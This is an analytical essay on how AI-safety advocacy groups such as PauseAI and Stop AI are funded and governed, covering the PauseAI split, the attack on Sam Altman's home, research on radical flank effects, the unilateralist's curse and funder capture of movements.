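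Sole control also has advantages, such as faster decisions. When the future founders of Stop AI wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, Elmore "kicked them out," she said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). A committee might have argued about it for weeks. But the same power also lets an organiser expel people who question how the money was spent.

A researcher on a personal grant may have no board or employer either, but that matters much less. If the researcher spends $85,000 on a study and gets the statistics wrong, somebody else can find the error, and only the people who signed the study have to defend it. But what an organiser says reflects on everyone who marches under the same name. A critic commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* quotes Elmore as writing that her posts on X "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to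 evince".

The volunteers may also have more at stake than the funder. If 100 people each give three hours a week for six months, they contribute 7,800 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. At only $15 an hour, that time is worth $117,000, more than Elmore asked for, yet the volunteers have the least control over how the organiser uses it.

### How PauseAI split

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US have always been separate organisations, despite their names. When a donor asked in late 2024 which to support, Elmore replied that they were separate partly because a group that lobbies in the United States has to follow American lobbying law closely. She wanted both to be fully funded but recommended her own, PauseAI US. At the time, Global had no full-time employees, its founder Joep Meindertsma was also running a company, and volunteers held leading positions, which she considered poor planning.

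By September 2026 the relationship had broken down. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is a public discussion of an email in which PauseAI Global's chief executive told supporters that the organisation no longer endorsed the current leaders of PauseAI US. In the passages commenters quote, Global objects to how those leaders treat people. It approves of pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on anyone's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and bad for a movement that has to win people over. Global added that it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

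Elmore thinks politeness is the wrong response to people who are putting everyone's life at risk. In a post supplied by one commenter, she wrote that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. She argued that such people reject the criticism because they are doing wrong, so gentler wording would not help. According to another commenter, she also thinks that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public condemnation brings in donations and recruits. She has called for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. Some people took this as a call for state violence, and others replied that lawful societies hold trials instead of using violence.

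Global's stated rule is too broad. Campaigners need to be able to call an executive untrustworthy after a string of broken promises, and even some people who dislike Elmore's methods called the distinction between actions and character absurd. One commenter suggested a better rule: an organisation should stick to facts its members can verify, such as a company's retreat from a published safety policy, and leave judgments about people to individuals. That only works if the leader's personal posts don't also speak for the organisation, and Elmore has said that her posts do.

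The practical complaint is more convincing. One person who had considered joining PauseAI UK reported holding back because PauseAI seemed to endorse Elmore's approach. An AI safety worker was tired of being compared to a defender of slavery. A critic of both groups would not donate to either while they shared a name. But these are a few people from one online community, which includes many friends and colleagues of the people Elmore criticises. At least one potential donor read her posts and liked much of their content. Nobody has measured how the wider American public reacts to her.

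At the time of the split, each side already had most of what it needed to carry on alone:

| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Dutch foundation | California nonprofit corporation and 501(c)(3) |
| Leader | Maxime Fournes | Holly Elmore |
| Supporters | Chapters in more than fifteen countries and a large online community | American local groups and their own online community |
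| Money | Its own donors, including the Future of Life Institute | Its own donors, including the Future of Life Institute |
| Name | PauseAI | PauseAI US |

Global could not dismiss Elmore, because she ran a separate corporation. It did have a charter for its federation, adopted on 26 March (PauseAI Global, 2026). Under the charter, new local groups need approval before they can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website, and recognised chapters get more support in return for more responsibility for the movement's reputation. A centre can withdraw support, approval and a place on the website, but a group with its own staff, donors and charity status can manage without them. The charter also came almost three years after PauseAI's first protest, and by then PauseAI US had spent two years building its own following.

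The two groups still shared a name, which neither wanted to give up. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in Global's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably rename his organisation to do it. Another commenter objected that renaming Global would let PauseAI US keep the brand as a reward for behaviour Global considered bad. Astral Codex Ten suggested that American volunteers ask Global about its plans to expand into the United States, join PauseAI US despite its flaws, or try a smaller group called StopTheRace.

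### What the funders could have done

The Future of Life Institute probably had the most influence, because it had funded both sides. PauseAI announced its own grant from the institute in 2025, when it had just over 600 members and was hiring for four paid posts. The institute could have required the two groups to agree in writing on how to use the name before paying either.

After the split, a commenter in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* proposed that a funder broker a deal. Elmore would give the name to the international organisation, set up a new group with a more combative name, and agree to be about 10% more careful in criticising people. Both approaches could then continue, and people could tell them apart. It would also cost money, since PauseAI US would have to replace its website and printed materials and explain itself again to every journalist and legislator who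 knew the old name.

Funders could also stop paying. Another commenter thought PauseAI US might well close for lack of money because so many people were already unhappy with Elmore. But closing it would punish the rest of the staff, who did not write the posts, and American volunteers would lose an organisation that trains them and takes them to meet legislators.

Money may have helped cause the split. One participant claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support PauseAI because the fund had stopped financing advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, and that the refusal had made Global nervous about its reputation. The claim is second-hand, and any such policy must be recent, because the fund supported several advocacy groups in 2025. If the claim is true, Global had a strong financial reason as well as a moral one to distance itself from Elmore.

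### Irreplaceable and the astroturfing charge

With a larger budget, a funder can pay for a team of organisers. Veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org launched Irreplaceable on 28 August 2026 to campaign for a pause in AI development and public control of the technology. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser would cover about a dozen campuses, contact many people, form political partnerships and run a programme for online creators.

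If each organiser handles a dozen campuses, covering 100 colleges takes nine organisers, who would cost $18,000 a week. Over the nine weeks from the launch to the end of October, that comes to about $160,000, nearly twice Elmore's request. Each organiser would earn $2,000 a week, close to the salary in her proposal, which worked out at about $1,900 a week.

Unlike Elmore in 2023, these organisers have an employer who can correct or dismiss them. But they are easier to accuse of astroturfing than a lone activist with a GoFundMe page. Protos quotes a sceptic who made that accusation, meaning that paid staff or hidden sponsors were passing off their campaign as a spontaneous popular one. Irreplaceable's privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but names no donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship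 for AI safety communicators said Irreplaceable started there.

Protos does not include a response from the campaign, but a partial answer is that paying an organiser is different from paying a protester. Trade unions have employed organisers for well over a century, and a worker who votes to strike after talking to one is still sincere. The $2,000 a week was for people coordinating a dozen campuses each, and Protos gives no evidence that anybody paid students to walk out. Much of its article is about effective altruism's old ties to criminals at FTX, which have no bearing on whether students are worried about AI.

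Hiding the donors is harder to defend. Students who knew that a research charity had helped start the campaign, and who was paying for it, could decide whether they minded. Some will feel used if they learn this from a hostile article after the walkout, and the accusation will damage their reputations as well as the staff's. Publishing the names of the largest donors before recruiting began would have removed most of the grounds for it. Irreplaceable could also show that the support is real by ending the paid posts at some colleges after October and counting how many of those colleges still hold events the next term.

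### Does pay drive out volunteers?

Elmore and Global disagreed about pay long before they fell out over manners. According to PauseAI US, Meindertsma wanted to give volunteers stipends, which is easy in the Netherlands, while Elmore wanted to hire employees to coordinate unpaid volunteers for protests and lobbying.

Stipends look riskier, because some people then receive money for work that others do for nothing. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested how small payments affect volunteers in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They sent pairs of Israeli teenagers door to door to collect for charity. Some pairs only heard a speech about the importance of the cause, while others were also promised 1% or 10% of what they collected, paid by the researchers. The unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for those on 1% and 219 for those on 10%. A small payment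 apparently made the task feel like a badly paid job. However, collecting for an afternoon is very different from running a local group for a year, and the study did not look at how volunteers react when somebody else gets a salary.

The group's gain depends heavily on that reaction. Suppose 100 volunteers each give three hours a week, and a funder pays for one full-time organiser who works 40 hours. The group gains nothing if each volunteer responds by doing 24 minutes less a week, but it gains 80 hours a week for one salary if the organiser's help leads each of them to do 24 minutes more.

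Volunteers' accounts favour the second possibility, at least when staff support volunteers instead of replacing them. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia described spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and leaving the first meeting confused and demoralised. New volunteers there now start from sample emails, can bring an experienced colleague to their first meeting, and get advice and materials from PauseAI Global. PauseAI says it welcomes volunteers because many AI safety organisations rely only on paid staff, which leaves a gap.

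PauseAI's numbers also show no sign that paying some people discouraged volunteers. It advertised its four paid posts in 2025, and by mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. But public worry about AI grew quickly over the same period, which could easily have hidden a small discouraging effect.

The more certain danger comes when salaries stop. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that Global could pay for the British group only until the end of June 2026, and a reader asked whether the group now had a month to raise £25,000. Fournes has said that if Global itself came close to running out of money, it would activate a plan to return to being run by volunteers. Volunteers can take over only if they already know how to do the work, for example because a paid organiser trained ten of them to meet legislators instead of attending every meeting alone.

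### Safeguards and their costs

A **fiscal sponsor** is the quickest safeguard for someone just starting, because it already has a board, an accountant and charity status. It often charges 5–10% of what the project raises, which would be $4,250 to $8,500 on Elmore's budget. The sponsor can refuse to pay for something illegal or outside the grant, but it would probably not notice a damaging post on X, because posting costs nothing and breaks no tax rule.

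Paying in instalments limits the funder's loss. If a donor divided $85,000 into three equal payments, two months apart, and stopped after the first, it would keep almost $57,000. Colbourn's gift of two months' expenses had a similar effect. But organisers paid this way spend their time reporting and asking for money. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore described answering many demanding questions for an online donor vote, ranking well and still not winning the prize money. Some donors who had read her answers gave separately, but she decided the process was no longer worth the effort. Short instalments can also make organisers cautious, as Gates sees in groups that expect to run out of money. A half-hour call and a one-page report every two months would avoid most of these problems.

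Funders can also set **rules of conduct**. CEEALAR, a British charity that Colbourn founded, offered free accommodation, food and a stipend to people working for a moratorium. Protests they organised had to follow a code of conduct, and CEEALAR kept the right to stop funding anybody whose work might damage its reputation. That protects the charity but gives organisers little idea of what would count as damage, so a cautious person might avoid any protest that could annoy somebody. PauseAI's rules are more specific, asking people to "critique ideas, not people" and naming a contact for reporting violations. But its code covers PauseAI's own events, online platforms and forums, so it would not cover a leader's personal X account, even though that account reaches far more people than most local meetings.

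Of these measures, only an **early board** gives somebody the power to replace the organiser. It need not cost much. The three board members of PauseAI's Dutch foundation can claim only their expenses. But its chairman was Meindertsma, the founder, and new organisers tend to choose friends who admire them for their boards. A funder could ask for at least one member whom the organiser did not pick, ideally somebody who has run a campaign before. It could require this before the organiser hires a first employee, because from then on another person's livelihood depends on the organiser's judgement. The board would have to leave everyday decisions to the organiser, or the group could miss its chance to hold a protest the day after a frightening incident.

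**Published accounts** let volunteers see where the money comes from and who gets paid. PauseAI's foundation planned to publish its first annual report only after the end of 2025, more than two and a half years after the first protest. A small group could report sooner at almost no cost. Manifund's page for PauseAI US listed every gift made through the site as it came in, so any volunteer could see that one donor had provided 90% of the money. The quarrel between the two PauseAIs was about words, so accounts would not have prevented it.

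**Votes by members** would give volunteers the power they lack, but only if the group can decide who counts as a member. PauseAI had a little over 600 members in mid-2025. In a single week of autumn 2026, 681 people signed up. If everyone who signed up could vote, that week's newcomers could have outvoted all the earlier members, and an AI company or a political party could have sent its own supporters. A safer arrangement would give votes to people who had taken part in, say, three activities in the past six months, and let them elect a minority of the board. They could question the organiser and see the accounts without being able to suddenly change the group's direction.

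None of this would have settled who owned the name. In 2024, while they were still on good terms, the two PauseAIs needed a written agreement on who would keep the name, the mailing list and the social media accounts if they parted. A lawyer could draft one in a few hours, and a funder could make it a condition of the first grant.

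## What harm can a funded movement do?

A funded movement can leave its cause worse off than if nobody had paid for it, whereas a failed research grant usually wastes only money and time. The movement can make AI safety one party's issue, help pass a harmful law that is hard to repeal, or convince officials that people who worry about AI are not worth meeting. Its members, or people who only read its forums, may commit crimes.

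Advocacy is riskier than research partly because advocates share a reputation. If one lobbyist misleads a senator's staff, they may refuse to see the next person who calls about AI, whereas one laboratory's bad paper on controlling AI doesn't make another laboratory's paper worse. Advocacy mistakes are also harder to undo than a bad paper, which a researcher can retract, because a campaigner who has annoyed a million people can't easily reach the same people with an apology.

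### When research does harm

The contrast does not hold for research that makes AI more capable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, hoping to influence how it handled safety. Safety researchers also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They wanted models to follow human wishes, but the method also made chatbots more useful and therefore easier to sell. Warnings about AI can also speed up its development. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of extinction from AI widely known, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that the book also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

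Nobody knows how much difference any of this made, because other people might have done the same work a little later. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as these donors think, bringing it forward by a few months could do more harm than all the embarrassing protests so far. A typical failure is probably worse in advocacy than in research, though the most extreme failures may well come from research. A funder can at least screen research by asking whether a company could use the result to build a stronger model, while it is harder to think of one question a funder could use to identify a harmful campaign.

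### Making AI safety one party's cause

Partisanship is dangerous mainly because most US laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose each party has 50 senators, and 31 from each support an AI bill, giving it enough votes to pass. A campaign then turns the bill into a Democratic cause, which wins over 17 more Democrats but loses 20 Republicans. The bill's supporters are now keener and better organised, but the bill has only 59 votes and fails.

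AI safety has not become aligned with either party so far, although the election spending of 2026 mostly brought Democrats into Congress. Some of the people behind it have attracted suspicion from opposite political sides. Transformer quotes a former Biden official as saying that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as close to the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

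Supporters of advocacy reply that AI will become political whatever safety donors do. Senator Bernie Sanders and opponents of data centres were already leading a popular backlash against the industry, which had its own super PACs. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump said he wanted AI companies to "self-police". Transformer argues that safety experts' long preference for private meetings left a vacuum that lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals have been filling.

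That is a good argument against staying silent, but it doesn't justify any particular campaign. A group that insults one party can still make the split deeper or bring it on sooner. A funder should compare the likely politics of AI with and without the grant.

### Laws that outlast the people who wanted them

A bad law can harm people for decades, including those who had nothing to do with it. The Tax Reform Act of 1969, which the Ford Foundation's grants helped provoke, still applies to every private foundation in the United States.

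A law can also fail when campaigners get what they asked for. Suppose Congress requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and each year developers halve the computing power they need to reach the same ability. After three years, a company can build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computing power, and the law may no longer cover it. Legislators may nevertheless believe that they have dealt with AI. Teles and Schmitt warned that small early victories can have this effect. A moratorium has a similar weakness, the "hardware overhang" that Elmore acknowledged in her proposal.

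Drafters can give a law an expiry date or let a regulator change the threshold. But an expiry date gives the industry a chance to block the law's renewal, and a regulator that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. The main AI laws are still too new to show how often these problems will arise. The risk comes as much from policy experts as from marchers, who rarely write thresholds.

### Losing credibility with officials

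Movements can lose officials' trust by making claims that turn out to be false. Predictions with specific dates are especially risky. If a group tells legislators that superintelligent AI will arrive by 2028 and it doesn't, opponents will repeat the prediction for years, even to advocates who never made it. The damage is hard to measure, because an aide who has stopped taking a group seriously will seldom tell it why.

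Officials and journalists may also judge a group by people it barely knows. In April 2026 Elmore flew to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Fortune that when she landed, people began asking her about a man who had attacked Sam Altman's house.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, authorities say, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the building. Nobody was hurt. Police say he was carrying more incendiary material and a manifesto that called for killing AI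 executives and their investors (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*, 2026).

In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life, and two federal charges carry maximums of 10 and 20 years. His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, in case she had helped him.

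On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers were not asking for it at that point. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. As of July, no court had decided whether he was guilty.

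Some commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and received no support from the group. In December 2025, he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

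PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator started deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also condemned the attack on the day it happened, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

He had also joined Stop AI's forum several months before the attack. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes, and never posted there again.

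### Did the movement cause it?

The posts show that Moreno-Gama spent time near the movement, but not that the movement made him violent. Suppose a few of the people who fear AI would turn violent in any case, and half of them first join a forum of people who agree with them. Half of the attackers would then have a record of posts there, even if the forum had never influenced anybody.

Messages in which other members encouraged him would be better evidence of a causal link, as would a higher rate of violence among members than among equally frightened people who had never joined. Neither has come to light. If his lawyer is right that he had psychosis, that is another possible explanation, though psychosis might also make a person unusually receptive to frightening ideas.

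Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues in Fortune that leaders who keep saying extinction is imminent can radicalise young, anxious followers without telling them to hurt anyone. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. Her argument is plausible, because somebody who believes a company is about to kill everyone may see a reason to kill its chief executive. That reasoning is bad, since OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its rivals would carry on, but a frightened 20-year-old may not think that far ahead.

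PauseAI replies that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, partly agrees. He told Fortune that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. PauseAI has an obvious interest in this theory, and if the charges are true, being on its server evidently did not restrain Moreno-Gama. But anyone it did restrain would not have made the news, so there is no way to count such cases.

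Violence over AI has sources other than warnings about extinction. In the same month, someone fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for a data centre. Transformer found that people in AI safety were quick to condemn the attack on Altman, while many social media users outside the field cheered it.

The attack gave the industry's defenders a new argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. Any reluctance the attack caused among legislators to meet advocates didn't last long, because several members of Congress came to hear Nate Soares that autumn. But the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation happened in between, so the attack may have done some damage that those events outweighed.

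### Stop AI and Pull the Plug

Direct action means interfering with an opponent's activities instead of asking officials to restrain them. It is civil disobedience when people openly and peacefully break a law to do it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI after breaking with PauseAI over this tactic. The group wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Its members have blocked office doors and have also chained them shut.

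Some of the protesters have been jailed over their protests. In December 2025 Reichstadter was in San Francisco County Jail, accused of breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Another protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail in August 2026 for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters.

Stop AI's worst crisis was internal. In the autumn of 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because people "just kind of shut down" when they get too scared. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat from the group's message and stormed out of a planning session in November, according to Farahn Morgan (2026) in UnHerd. According to Fortune, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during the dispute and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence.

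On 21 November, colleagues found his home unlocked and empty. Callers told police he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI warned the major AI companies and the public that he might be a danger to himself or others, though it knew of no specific threat. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

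Stop AI acted responsibly in the emergency by warning its opponents' security staff about one of its own founders. But its founders had left PauseAI because they found the rules there too strict, and a group that starts this way is more likely to attract people who will find its own rules too strict. Elmore protected her organisation's reputation by throwing them out, but she could not control what they did next, and they continued in a smaller group with fewer people to restrain them.

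Pull the Plug's direct action has been milder. Its activists unfurled a banner at a London hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and shouted until people wrestled them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. Some of its activists used to belong to Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one had glued herself to roads. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive", because they let AI companies tell the public their critics are criminals.

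### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Fournes predicts a negative radical flank effect, in which the public blames a movement's moderate groups for what its radicals do. The effect can also be positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", looked for the effect in charitable donations. *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* traces the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, which suggests that white donors did not punish the whole movement for its radicals. The income of the two most radical groups generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped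 the moderates raise money.

His data are weak, however. Mary Nell Morgan points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also left out the income of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although he thought fear of such groups drove people towards the moderates. Donors may simply have given more because the movement was famous and winning. His figures are decent evidence against a general backlash among donors, but they can't show that radicals caused the increase.

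Experiments can separate cause from coincidence. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about a group with moderate or radical tactics and a moderate or radical agenda, then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the group with radical tactics blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks in blood. In the second, on climate change, it damaged property and threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel employees.

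Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the second. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the tactics lowered support for the radical group itself by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained. Support for the wider cause did not change.

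In these experiments, moderate groups gained support when other groups in their movement used radical tactics, but a radical agenda made no consistent difference. This casts doubt on PauseAI US's hope that its demand for a pause will make milder safety measures look politically possible. The participants were ordinary people rating organisations, though, and a legislator choosing between two bills might react differently.

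Social Change Lab tested this idea on a real protest in Britain. It had YouGov survey the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

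There was no comparison group that had missed the protest, and the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. The published figures suggest that the summit, or something else, mattered more than growing awareness of Just Stop Oil. Average awareness of the group rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If all these numbers are in the same units, multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in support.

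The survey also contains a hint of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who didn't. The pattern was statistically clear when the researchers compared different people, but not when they tracked changes in the same people over the fortnight, so the protest may not have caused it.

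Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Simpson had also led the two experiments, so the positive results don't come from entirely separate teams.

Other studies have had less favorable results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that reading about extreme protests lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. More extreme protests did more damage, and moderate groups did not benefit. Two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, had mixed results. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruption hurt the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence that it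 reduced support for the wider movement.

Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that radical tactics make the radicals themselves unpopular. Moderates gain little, if anything, and the effect on the cause is uncertain.

### Does this apply to AI?

The AI movement is badly placed to benefit from its radicals, because few people can tell its groups apart. Social Change Lab itself suspects that radicals help most in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is much clearer. By the end of the M25 protests, 92% of people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has campaigned in Britain since the 1970s. PauseAI and Stop AI are new and small, and their names are so similar that Fortune published a guide to them after the attack on Altman.

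Simpson and colleagues also warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Opponents of AI regulation have a strong incentive to try this. But a moderate group that publicly rejects the radicals' tactics might gain more than the experiments suggest, because the fictional moderates in the experiments never did so.

These studies provide little evidence about the effects of a firebombing. The M25 protest was nonviolent, and the fictional activists attacked cars and buildings, not somebody's home at night. The researchers also didn't measure what legislators did, which matters most to a group that wants a treaty. A donor who pays for blockades hoping to make PauseAI look moderate is therefore relying on a small effect that other researchers could not reproduce, in a movement where it is less likely to work.

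### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful funders can pay for a harmful movement if any one of them can act alone. If ten funders separately consider a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The project therefore has about a 65% chance of being funded.

When each member of a group can act without the others, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is often the one who has made a mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It applies just as well to ten researchers each deciding whether to publish a dangerous result.

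Funders could protect themselves by requiring more than one approval. The table also includes a second project, a good one, which each funder has a 60% chance of approving.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Over 99% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 99% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost never | 0.6% |

In the last row, every funder has a veto. That stops the harmful project but also almost every good one. Even if each funder recognised good projects 90% of the time, all ten would approve a given good project only 35% of the time. Advocacy would suffer most, because it divides funders more than research does. If every funder had held a veto in 2023, PauseAI US would very likely never have started.

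Requiring two or three approvals looks much better, but the figures hold only if funders decide independently. The Center for AI Policy's case suggests that they don't always. If all ten relied on a single adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, the harmful project would go ahead in 10% of cases instead of 65%. Requiring more approvals would not reduce that 10%, because every funder would make the same mistake.

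Existing funds differ in how easily they could fund a harmful group. The S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a group that the others think is harmful. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager can block a grant that two others strongly support, because two scores of +5 and one of -5 average 1.7, well below the fund's threshold.

A funder who acts alone can still ask the others why they refused. If they only had better uses for the money, that is no reason to hold back, but if even one of nine funders warns that the person will get somebody hurt, the funder should follow up with a phone call before sending the money.

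Vetoing grants also can't stop people who don't need one. A handful of volunteers held PauseAI's first protest, and blocking an office door takes little more than a chain. If cautious funders refused every protest group, angry people would still protest, but fewer of them would have experienced staff to plan the event or a moderator to notice a worrying message.

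## Can a movement stay independent of the people who pay for it?

A movement can accept large gifts without letting donors direct it, but donors still shape it, mostly by deciding which of its groups grow. A group that depends on one donor may also change its plans to please that donor without being asked. AI safety advocacy relies heavily on a few donors, some of whom own shares in AI companies. There is little evidence so far that any of them has made a group drop a demand, though outsiders would struggle to see such pressure.

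### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-known study of this problem is Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). It concerns the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation whose lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. The NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching in its early years, and Francis argues that schools were not its own first choice. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives in 1922, and a year later it persuaded the Supreme Court that a trial dominated by a mob is unfair.

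Francis blames the change on movement capture, in which a funder uses its money to move an organisation towards the funder's priorities. The funder here was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young man who objected to inherited wealth, gave it about $1 million in 1922 and told its directors not to control the groups they supported. An early grant paid for newspaper advertisements about the anti-lynching bill. In May 1929, as the money ran down, the directors stopped taking applications and began to design projects themselves. Their plans for the NAACP then shrank:

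| Date | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | About $300,000 proposed | Equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching |
| May 1930 | $100,000 approved | Lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing |
| 1933 | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved | Schools and transport |
| 1934 | The same $10,000 | Schools |

Lynching had the smallest line in the first budget and none in the second. Francis also read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. In every year up to 1931, the board discussed racial violence more than labour, voting or education. After that, discussion of education rose sharply.

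She suggests that funders gain influence because movements are short of money. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP and no donor had given it $1,000 or more. Its legal defence fund held $1,068 in 1924, so the grant approved in 1930 was more than 90 times as large. An organisation in that position can hardly refuse. The funder can tie its money to a new goal, or it can pay for something the organisation already cares about a little. The second is harder to notice because the organisation can honestly say it always cared about the subject.

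Francis's most vivid evidence comes from letters written in March 1930. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, scolded the NAACP's Walter White for being slow with cost estimates. White asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." He sent the draft with a note saying he had "no pride of authorship".

### Who captured whom?

The legal historian John Fabian Witt makes the main objection in *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022), where he argues that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for choosing schools. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had asked the fund in 1924 for money to study unequal schooling. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and sat on the fund's board, told his fellow directors that the country's 12 million Black Americans were its largest group of unorganised workers.

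The argument was shrewd because most of the directors cared mainly about trade unions and distrusted the courts. They approved the grant by only six votes to five. If the fund was imposing its priorities on the NAACP, nearly half of the fund's own directors did not share those priorities.

The sums also seem too small to have bought control of the movement. After the stock market crash, the fund paid barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000, and only about 3% of its total spending went to the lawsuits. Yet the NAACP and its lawyers pursued the school cases for more than two decades. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025) also rejects the common view of the campaign as a middle-class project of elite lawyers and philanthropists.

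Francis accepts that the leaders acted strategically, but argues that choosing between one donor's plan and no money is not a free choice, particularly for a Black organisation when white people controlled most of the country's wealth. She also accepts that the NAACP never entirely stopped campaigning against lynching.

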